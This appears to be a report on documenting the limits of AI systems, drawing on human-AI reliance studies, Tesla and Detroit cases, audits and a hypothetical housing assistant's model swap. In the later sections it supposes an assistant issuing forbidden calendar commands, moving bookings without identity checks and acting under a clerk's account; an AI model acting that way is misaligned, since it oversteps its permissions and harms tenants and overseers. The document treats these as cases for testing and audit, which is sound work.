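Workers earned more when a single combination of features, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two. Random errors made learning much harder. In one version, Marvin misjudged 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the rest. Only about half the workers chose the better option in a typical round, and practice barely helped. The payoffs may partly explain this, because accepting Marvin's verdict on an object that didn't fit the pattern earned only one cent on average in this version.

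These results favour limitations entries that name one plain sign, such as "handwritten letter", over entries that combine several conditions. They don't show that a written entry would have worked as well as feedback, since no worker received one. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, so the remaining workers probably learned faster than most staff would.

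Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people, while they were using an AI, where it failed. The 225 participants each labelled 30 hotel reviews (as genuine or fake), satellite images or photographs of birds. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus a short note whenever an item belonged to a type that the AI often got wrong. The note might say that the AI was only 20% accurate on that type. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right on 95% of ordinary items, 40% of one difficult type and 20% of another.

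Participants with the AI and the notes scored about 14 percentage points higher than people working alone on the review task (95% interval 6 to 22), and about 8 points higher on the bird task (0 to 16). The satellite task showed no significant difference, but people working alone already got about 90% of those images right. An office that has already bought an assistant needs to compare the AI with notes to the AI without them, and that difference in overall accuracy was not significant in any of the three tasks.

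The notes did not always help with the items they described. On reviews, participants did no better on the items that carried a warning, and the gain came from the ordinary ones, where they followed an AI that was usually right. This is surprising because a review is either genuine or fake, so on the type where the AI was right only 20% of the time, anyone who reversed its answer would have been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

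The notes worked better on two similar woodpecker species. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and the notes removed that disadvantage. The participants could tell the woodpeckers apart once they had a reason to look. A clerk who can look up the correct repair rule is in a similar position.

### Warnings and stated uncertainty

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a language model's answer from its wording. Across its experiments, 301 participants each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants couldn't see.

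Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Participants who read the standard explanations rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

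The researchers also had the models begin answers with a statement of certainty, such as "I am not sure", and analysed only the cases in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants' estimates became more accurate, so a statement of uncertainty at the moment of use can change what people believe. But participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their accuracy there did not improve. Most didn't know the subject. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones, but better models wouldn't give participants the knowledge they lacked.

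Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful. The 400 online participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They answered first alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. One group saw the plain advice. A second saw it with a fixed disclaimer that they should verify the information. A third saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw an argument that left the answer implicit.

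Bo and colleagues then looked at the cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice. The logic questions gave these results:

| How the advice appeared | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

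All three changes reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, which measures how well people separate good advice from bad. This is a rare example of written text helping on its own, but the evidence is fairly weak. The improvement was the only significant one among twelve comparisons of this ratio across the two tasks, with a p-value of 0.04, so it could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars. Participants also saw it only a few times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

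Other research on general warnings is less encouraging. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) report a randomised trial with medical students who used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The standard warning did not change how often students took ChatGPT's advice.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, including this trial, and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, while more specific information about where an AI fails looks promising. The second conclusion is tentative because it rests mostly on Cabrera and colleagues and on Steyvers and colleagues. None of the 18 studies compared a subject that people regard as risky with one they regard as safe, so it is unknown whether a clerk who learns that answers about gas are error-prone will read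 them more carefully than answers about opening hours.

Blanchard and colleagues also report that people rely less on wrong answers when those answers cite sources, perhaps because sources make checking easier. Explanations without sources can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. For the housing assistant, a link to the repair rule would probably help more than a paragraph of reasoning.

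A newer experiment shows why an office should count both how often people reject correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time, and the researchers varied how it was presented. With one presentation, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. The presentation changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told good advice from bad. Participants therefore made the right choice at best 62% of the time with the first presentation and 67% with the second, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice. An office that counted only overrides of wrong advice would have preferred the first presentation, even though its overall result was worse.

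### Automation bias after training and instructions

Automation bias takes two forms. A person may follow a wrong recommendation, or may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Both can happen even to people who know that the system makes mistakes.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented patient cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice given to one group. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the group with flawed advice had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable to bad advice after 20 hours of training, but it doesn't show how much the training helped, because both groups had taken the course.

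Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people who oversee an AI agent. They gave 36 participants six programming tasks each and had the agent write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had an error that an automatic check caught in two, and had an error that the check missed in two. All participants read in the introductory instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code. This is close to how a limitations document works, since participants learned about the limit beforehand and then had to remember it.

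Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Every participant had the instruction, so the experiment can't show whether it helped, but it clearly wasn't enough. If the office's clerks caught errors at this rate rather than the assumed 80%, about 31 of the 48 wrong answers a month on changed rules would remain, instead of 13. The clerks may well do better, though, because comparing an answer with a published rule is probably easier than finding a subtle programming error.

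Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. For the housing office, this suggests choosing reviewers who know the repair rules over those who use AI most.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed its check, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the hidden error. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Halfway through the session, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of hidden errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

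Professional developers take similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are hard to give up because they save time and are usually harmless.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's owner manuals described Autopilot's steering feature as intended for fully attentive drivers on controlled-access highways. These conditions were part of the system's operational design domain, but drivers could turn on the feature on other roads.

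US safety agencies had objected to this gap for years. In 2016, a Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road in Florida, killing the car's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't order changes, examined the crash and recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they had designed them for. Tesla maintained that the driver decides where a driver-assistance system is suitable. Other carmakers had shown that a restriction was possible, including General Motors, which launched a system in 2017 that worked only on highways the company had mapped.

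The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can seek recalls, concluded that the controls on Tesla's Autopilot might not be enough to prevent misuse. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and checks through a software update. The agency closed its investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because some updated cars had crashed.

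The main court case concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee's Tesla Model S was on Autopilot when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed.

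In August 2025 a jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. The Chamber wants the court to reject any duty to add safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punitive damages have no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The appeal could reduce the award or change the law on how far a manufacturer must go to prevent misuse.

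Tesla's advertising had also contradicted the manual. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 commercial that told viewers the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". A driver who saw the commercial but never opened the manual would have had a very different idea of the system's limits. The housing company's sales page could mislead a clerk in the same way, even if the company wrote its list of excluded uses carefully.

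### Face recognition in Detroit

Face-recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns the people who look most similar. The suspect may not be in the database, so police forces commonly treat a match as a lead that officers have to investigate. The ACLU of Maryland quotes one such policy, adopted in Detroit in 2019, which forbids officers to consider a match a positive identification.

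In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a crime he had not committed. The state police had matched an old driving licence photograph of him to an image from the shop's security video. Their report warned in capital letters that the match was only a lead and not probable cause for an arrest. Detroit police then put his photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him. Williams's lawsuit, as described in the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, alleged that the detective misled the judge by leaving important facts out of the warrant application.

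The police had technically gone beyond the match by using a lineup, but the lineup added very little evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing him with the same video was likely to see the resemblance too. The housing office could make a similar mistake if a clerk checked an answer about a changed rule by searching the assistant's own rule store. If the store still held the old rule, the answer and the check would both be wrong.

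Detroit police made another wrongful arrest after tightening their written policy. The department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that after Williams's arrest it had created a policy requiring three independent sign-offs before investigators could use a match. The policy also allowed them to use a match only as a tip. In February 2023, officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. They had again gone from a match to a photo lineup. The sign-offs controlled whether a match could enter an investigation, but the problem was what officers did with it afterwards.

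The city settled Williams's lawsuit on 28 June 2024 and paid him $300,000. ACLU of Michigan lists the main terms:

- Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition match, or on a lineup that directly follows one.
- They may not hold a lineup based solely on a match, without independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour.
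- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.
- A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The settlement forbids officers from going straight from a match to a lineup. An officer could accept the earlier description of a match as "only a lead" and still take that step. A judge or supervisor can also check whether officers had independent evidence before the lineup. The terms alone don't show whether the rule has prevented wrongful arrests.

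### How far enforcement explains the failures

Both cases suggest that a written limit fails when nobody enforces it. The limits were accurate, but drivers and detectives had reasons to ignore them, and for years nothing stopped them. This probably holds for anyone who wants to use a system beyond its limits. A clerk with a long queue may be tempted to summarise applicants' files with the housing assistant even if the context document forbids it, so software should block the files.

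The two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, though, because they are well known as failures. A driver who read the manual and kept Autopilot off country roads would not appear in a crash report. Partial enforcement also did not prevent every failure, since Woodruff was arrested after the sign-off policy was introduced and some Teslas crashed after the recall. To work, such measures have to apply at the step where people make the mistake.

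Enforcement doesn't explain the experiments well either. Bo and colleagues paid participants a bonus for correct answers, and the physicians had no obvious reason to prefer a wrong diagnosis. Both groups failed because they didn't recognise the bad advice. Requiring a clerk to review every flagged answer will make her open the conversation, but to notice the error she needs the current rule in front of her, enough time and some knowledge of repairs.

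Written warnings can work without enforcement, as an example from medicine shows. In the early 1980s US health officials began warning parents not to give aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. From 1986 the government required a warning on the label, but aspirin stayed on open sale. Reported cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year from 1987 onwards. The label was not the only cause, since news coverage and doctors' advice clearly helped. Conditions were also unusually good, because parents wanted to protect their children, could usually tell when a child had flu or chickenpox, and could buy another painkiller at the same shop.

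Some of the housing assistant's limits meet similar conditions. A tenant knows whether her letter is handwritten, wants a correct answer and can telephone the office instead. A short notice beside the upload button might be enough for many tenants, and the office could test it by counting how many handwritten letters tenants still upload. A notice that the assistant "can make mistakes" meets only one of these conditions, that the tenant wants a correct answer.

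Documents can also be worth keeping even when readers ignore them, partly because of liability, although a written limit protects a company less than it may hope. Blanchard and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information about fares, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. A record of known limits can even count against a company, because it shows that the company knew about a danger and could have acted. That gives the company a reason to fix the problem but also, unfortunately, to write less down.

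The other reason is that records help people learn from failures. Because Tesla had said where drivers should use Autopilot, investigators could compare that with where the car let them use it and recommend a specific change. Detroit can audit its old cases only if its files show how officers used each match. In the housing office, a dated entry on changed rules would help the repairs manager work out whether a wrong answer came from a known limit, a clerk who missed it, or a fault that nobody had tested for. Each needs a different fix. If clerks keep missing a limit that the document describes correctly, putting the current rule beside the answer they are checking would probably help more than rewriting the entry.

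## Auditing the documents and keeping them current

The repairs manager can trace a wrong answer to a dated entry only if the entry is true and describes the assistant tenants are using. Entries can become wrong without anyone noticing, such as when the laboratory replaces the model or the company copies a figure from last year's test. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that organisations keep assessing whether their documentation meets its objectives, but let each organisation choose the method.

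### The audit procedure

An audit compares the documents with evidence from elsewhere. The auditor should be someone who wrote neither document, perhaps a colleague from another city department, and needs access to the running system, the test records and the logs. For the housing assistant, six checks might take a week:

1. Check that the documents describe the version in use. The company exports the version of every component from the running system, and the auditor compares the export with the record.
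2. Trace a sample of claims to test records. For each claim, the auditor gets the questions, transcripts and grades, and recalculates the figure.
3. Compare the purpose statement with the sales page, the contract and the text tenants see on the screen.
4. Compare the permitted tools with a month of logs.
5. Retest some of the limits with new questions.
6. Ask the people who run the assistant what they would do at each limit.

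The first check will nearly always find differences, and the auditor has to decide which ones matter. The office corrects its rule store every week, so the live version will be newer than the one the testers used. Three corrected rules don't affect the entry on handwriting, but new speech software leaves every entry about telephone calls without test evidence until someone tests again.

The sample in the second check can be fairly small. If the two documents contain 80 testable claims and eight of them have no recorded test, an auditor who picks 25 claims at random has about a 4% chance of missing all eight. The auditor should also trace every claim about emergencies and identity checks, sampled or not. A claim without a record may still be true, but the office should mark it "not tested" until someone finds the record or repeats the test.

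For the third check, suppose the chat window opens with "Ask me anything about your home". This greeting encourages tenants to ask about eviction, which the purpose statement excludes. Changing the greeting is easier than catching those questions afterwards.

The logs in the fourth check should come from the calendar and the other connected systems, because the assistant's own log may omit an action. The auditor lists every kind of command issued during the month and the account used for each. A calendar change at 3 a.m. under a clerk's name suggests that the assistant is using her account. The auditor should also look for permissions that the assistant never used, since the office can usually remove them without affecting the assistant's work.

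A retest can use fewer questions than the original test because it only has to check whether the recorded error rate is still plausible. For the entry on recently changed rules, that rate is 6%. Suppose the auditor asks 50 new questions and gets seven wrong answers. If the true rate were still 6%, only about 3% of such retests would produce seven or more errors, so the office should repeat the full test. Three or four wrong answers would not be a concern.

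Clerks can often recite the right procedure without following it, so the sixth check works best with real material. The auditor can show a clerk a conversation and ask what she would do next, without mentioning which limit it involves. A stronger test is to put known wrong answers into the clerks' review queue. The auditor first tells the clerks that this will happen from time to time and makes sure that no tenant receives the answers. If clerks catch 24 of 40, their rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%, whereas the oversight plan assumed 80%. At 60%, about 22 wrong answers on changed rules would get through each month instead of 13.

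Some signs of a paper exercise are visible before the audit begins:

- Every entry has the same date, shortly before the launch.
- The only limits are ones that the laboratory's system card also lists.
- Entries that used to be "unknown" now have content, but nobody has run a new test.
- There have been incidents or complaints, but no revision followed any of them.
- No stopping rule has ever come into effect, and nobody has rehearsed one.
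- The clerks don't know where to find the document.

A new system may have the same date on every entry for innocent reasons, but several of these signs together justify checking a larger sample of claims.

### How complete published documents are

Outsiders can run only a small part of this audit on the documents developers publish. They can see whether a developer filled in a field, but they can rarely check whether the content is true.

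The largest count covers Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI*, checked which standard sections each card contained. Fewer than half of the models on the platform had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, compared with 17% for limitations and 15% for evaluation. The cards date from 2022, so these percentages are out of date.

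For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers score large developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the wages they pay for data labour. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that ten developers averaged 37 out of 100 in the first edition, in October 2023, and that 14 developers averaged 58 in the follow-up. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 companies averaged 40 in the December 2025 edition, the latest available. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens once people use their models.

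The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including the two at the bottom. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that seven companies submitted reports on their own models and the researchers prepared the other six. A company that prepares its own report can include facts that an outsider might not find.

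The housing company sells an agent, so *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Leon Staufer and colleagues, 2026) is closer to its situation. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents, using public material and correspondence with developers. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. A buyer who wants to know how an agent behaves with real tools will therefore usually have to ask the supplier or run the tests.

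Some of the missing information may exist but not be public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organisations, describes public documentation improving unevenly while providers increasingly share information privately. Private sharing may suit a regulator with a right to the information, but a city housing office has no such right.

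A false document can also score high on any of these measures. The housing company would get credit for publishing an error rate of 6% even if the true rate were 20%.

### Mandatory documentation in US health software

The United States recently tried to make this kind of documentation compulsory, then decided against it. The rule covered decision-support tools in electronic health records, such as software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals had reason to want better information about these tools. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that a widely used sepsis model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis at one university hospital and performed substantially worse overall than its developer had reported.

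The federal health IT office, known as ONC, runs a certification programme for health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of hospitals had it in 2021. A rule that ONC issued in January 2024 required certified software with a predictive tool to make 31 "source attributes" available to users from the start of 2025. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the developer, the source of funding, intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. The text had to be in plain language and available on the screen or through a link. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools. AHIMA (2024), which represents health information professionals, supported the display of source attributes.

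In December 2025 the office, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed removing both requirements. It wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also had no evidence that the rule had led hospitals to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data. When the office adopted the rule, it estimated that better sepsis models alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now believed these benefits were not materialising. Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background for the information. They also objected that other technology companies could sell similar tools without the same duties. The office also cited a presidential order to remove barriers to AI.

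The complaint about unequal treatment is reasonable, because a hospital faces the same risk whichever kind of company supplies its sepsis model. The evidence on use is much weaker. The attributes had been available for less than a year, and no one was required to publish how often people opened them. The developers could presumably have counted this in their software, and the office could have asked for the figures before deciding. The office's source for the point about clinicians was a letter from the developers' trade association, whose members bore the cost of complying.

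Most commenters opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health AI blog. Some argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers. A clinician on a night shift has little use for a description of training data, but a hospital's procurement and safety teams can use it to decide whether to buy a tool and later to compare its performance with what the vendor promised. Few of these uses would appear in records of doctors opening labels during care.

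ONC removed both requirements anyway. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October and takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Comments did change other parts of the rule. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the office had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14, revised seven and kept 39. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, so the cost of the source attributes can't be worked out from it. The EHR Association (2026), the developers' trade group, welcomed several of the changes but didn't mention the attributes.

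The episode is a poor test of whether documentation works, because nobody measured its use by the teams most likely to need it. It does show a weakness in ONC's mandate. Developers had to supply the attributes, but the certification rule did not require hospitals to read them before switching on a tool, so no approval record existed to answer the office's question. A city that requires limitations documents from its suppliers could avoid this problem by recording which entries changed a purchase, a permission or a rota.

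Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask again whenever the vendor updates the model. Large hospitals will probably find this easier than small ones, which have less influence over vendors and fewer people to read the answers.

Nonalgorithmic also argues for keeping records of human review, with an example from a Medicare pilot that uses AI to assess requests for treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%, which means they approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Some of these reversals may be expected, if the AI is meant to approve the easy cases and pass on the others. Without a record of the reviews, no one could ask whether they were.

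### Criticisms of documentation

Whoever writes a limitations document usually gains by keeping it vague. Nobody can disprove "may be less accurate on some inputs", whereas "misreads one handwritten letter in ten" could lose the company a sale and later appear in a lawsuit. Buyers can counter this by accepting only entries that give a condition, a rate and a test date, and by auditing those. Candour may also hurt sales less than companies fear. When Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, downloads tended to rise afterwards. Amironesei and Dunietz note that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions. A company can still avoid tests that would produce bad news. The housing office can prevent that only by listing the conditions to test in the contract, or by paying for some tests itself.

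A second criticism is that detail helps attackers. The public version should therefore leave out the wording of a successful attack, but an entry on failures with blurred photographs gives an attacker very little. Amironesei and Dunietz list tiered access as one way to distribute documents. A company may use security as an excuse to withhold ordinary failures, so the auditor should see the full version and check the reason for each omission.

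Certifiers may have conflicts of interest as well. AIUC benefits when more companies seek AIUC-1 certificates, and few would apply if most applicants failed. ElevenLabs, which holds a certificate, also contributed to the voice requirements. In AIUC's favour, an insurer loses money when an agent it covers fails, so it has a reason to want proper tests. But this incentive applies only to losses that lead to a claim, and a tenant who wrongly pays for a boiler part may never find out about the mistake.

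*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) provides good evidence from another field that the way auditors are paid affects what they report. It describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. Measuring pollution is simpler than auditing an AI agent, so the effect may not be the same size, but a city can still choose and pay the auditor itself and recheck a few of the results.

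Critics also point out that documents go stale. Adding detail, which helps with vagueness, makes this problem worse.

### Detail, clarity and freshness

Amironesei and Dunietz treat these qualities as competing. A more thorough document contains more of what readers need, but it can overwhelm them and is harder to keep up to date. Documenting throughout a system's life, instead of at the end, also takes more staff time and complicates the work. The draft leaves each organisation to decide how to balance these qualities for its own aims and readers.

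Some invented figures show how quickly the work grows. If the housing assistant's full record has 80 entries and each takes 20 minutes to recheck, rechecking them all takes almost 27 hours. Few offices would keep doing that for long if the assistant were updated every month. A record with 30 entries would take ten hours.

Modular design reduces the conflict. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend separate components that an author can replace, shorten or leave out. If each entry names the parts of the assistant it depends on, a new version of the speech software affects only the telephone entries. Software can fill in version numbers and dates, which leaves people more time for the entries that need judgement. The draft also recommends a coordinator, called a documentarian, who collects material from the experts but doesn't write everything alone.

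According to the draft, a document presented as current should match the latest version of the system, and one that includes results from after release should show the date of its last update. Amironesei and Dunietz leave it to organisations how to store and mark older versions. The housing office should keep them all, because a tenant may dispute in June what the assistant told her in January, and the office will need to know the limits that applied in January.

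Where the three qualities still conflict, the office would do better to cut entries than to let them go stale. A clerk who relies on an out-of-date limit may check the wrong conversations. The office should first cut entries that have never changed anyone's decision, such as the one on stiff wording, unless they concern a rare but serious harm.

### Events that force a revision

A yearly review is too slow for a system whose components change every month. The office and the company should agree in advance which events require a revision, and how they will learn of each one:

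| Event | How the office finds out | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier changes the model | Notice required by contract; weekly comparison of versions | Versions, every measured rate, confidence thresholds |
| New tool | Request to add it to the permitted list | Tools, permissions, limits, reversibility, misuse |
| New user group | Office's own plans; languages and channels in the logs | Users, languages, inputs, untested combinations |
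| Incident | Complaints, clerks' reports, calendar log | The entry that should have covered it, and its oversight measure |
| Drift in inputs | Monthly counts by topic, language and channel | Expected numbers, staffing, and rates if the mix has changed |
| Withdrawal of the system or a component | Supplier's notice or office's decision | End date, replacement service, who keeps the records |

Drift is a gradual change in what people send to the system, and it is the easiest of these events to miss because nobody decides on it. Suppose the city rewrites a large part of its repair rules, and conversations about recently changed rules rise from 800 to 2,400 a month. Even if the error rate is still 6%, the assistant would give 144 wrong answers a month instead of 48. If the detector works as before, clerks would have 2,540 cases to review, which would take 127 hours instead of 59. The limitations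 entry would still be accurate, but the clerks could no longer carry out the oversight plan. A simple trigger would be to revise the plan whenever a monthly count differs from the recorded one by more than half.

After an incident that the document didn't cover, the office needs to add an entry to it, marked "not tested" until testers have measured the failure rate. A single incident shows that a failure can happen but gives almost no information about how often.

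When a system is withdrawn, its documents need a final revision because people may keep trying to use it, such as tenants who text the assistant's old number. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system must also keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

### Changes planned in advance

Retesting everything after each small change would be wasteful, and seeking new approval each time could delay useful repairs. The EU AI Act addresses this in Annex IV. Point 2(f), in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy, requires the technical file of a high-risk system to describe in detail, where applicable, any changes to the system and its performance that the provider has determined beforehand, along with the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. Point 2(g) requires dated and signed test reports for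 these changes too.

Changes foreseen in the initial conformity assessment are not substantial modifications, so they need no new assessment. Article 43 confirms this for systems that continue to learn after release. It is less clear how precisely a provider has to foresee a replacement model that doesn't exist yet. A sentence such as "we may update the model from time to time" would probably not be enough, since point 2(f) requires a detailed description and the sentence doesn't mention performance.

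The Act doesn't prescribe a format, but the US Food and Drug Administration has a useful one for medical devices that contain AI. Under its 2024 guidance, a predetermined change control plan describes the planned modifications, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The housing assistant is not a medical device and probably not a high-risk system, but its contract could include the same three parts.

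### Replacing the housing assistant's model

Suppose the laboratory announces in January 2027 that it will retire the assistant's language model on 31 March, and the company wants to move to the successor. Under the change plan already in the contract, the company may install a new model from the same laboratory without fresh approval if the tools and permissions stay the same, the model meets the plan's conditions in testing, and the company can restore the old model within an hour. The company cannot restore the old model once the laboratory has switched it off, so the move has to finish well before the end of March.

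The company begins with the successor's system card, which may reveal changes in inputs or safeguards that need tests of their own. It then runs both models inside the full assistant, on the same questions and with a copy of the calendar. The results might be these:

| Test | Old model | New model | Condition | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently changed rules | 12 of 200 wrong | 8 of 200 wrong | At most 20 wrong | Yes |
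| Refusals to Spanish repair questions | 6 of 200 | 19 of 200 | At most 10 | No |
| Bookings moved without confirmed identity | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | None | Yes |
| Forbidden commands sent to the calendar | 0 of 300 | 4 of 300 | None | No |
| Wrong answers above the 90% confidence threshold | 9 of 600 (1.5%) | 28 of 800 (3.5%) | At most 2% | No |

The condition for changed rules allows 20 errors because a limit of 12 would often reject, by chance, a model just as good as the old one. The eight errors also don't prove that the new model is better. Suppose both models got the same five questions wrong, the old one alone got another seven wrong, and the new one alone got another three wrong. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about a third of the time. The three new errors are worth a closer look because clerks haven't dealt with them before.

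The identity tests need two rows because they involve two safeguards, the model's refusals and the calendar's block. The old model refused all 300 requests, but the new one complied with four, and only the calendar's block stopped the changes. No appointment moved, but the entry "The assistant refused all 300 requests" would now be false, and the office would depend on one safeguard instead of two.

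Confidence scores don't carry over between models either. At the same 90% threshold, the new model answers more questions and gets more of them wrong. The company raises the threshold to 96%, where the new model answers 680 of 1,000 questions and gets ten wrong, or about 1.5%. That matches the old error rate and leaves 80 fewer questions for clerks. If the company had kept the threshold at 90%, tenants would have received more wrong answers, and the documentation would still have listed the same threshold.

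The company also rewrites the standing instructions to reduce the Spanish refusals and the forbidden commands. It then has to repeat all the tests, because new instructions can affect answers that were fine before, and it should include some new questions. If the second round meets every condition, the company can send a tenth of conversations, about 1,000, to the new model for a month. Clerks might read 300 of them in 15 hours. If anything goes wrong, the company restores the old model.

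The office updates the documents on the day it switches to the new model version. It enters the version in the context document and records the new rate, test date and threshold in each limitations entry that was retested. Any other entry goes back to "not tested" for the new version. The office archives the old documents with their dates of use and records why the model changed, since readers sometimes need to know the reason for an update to apply it properly.

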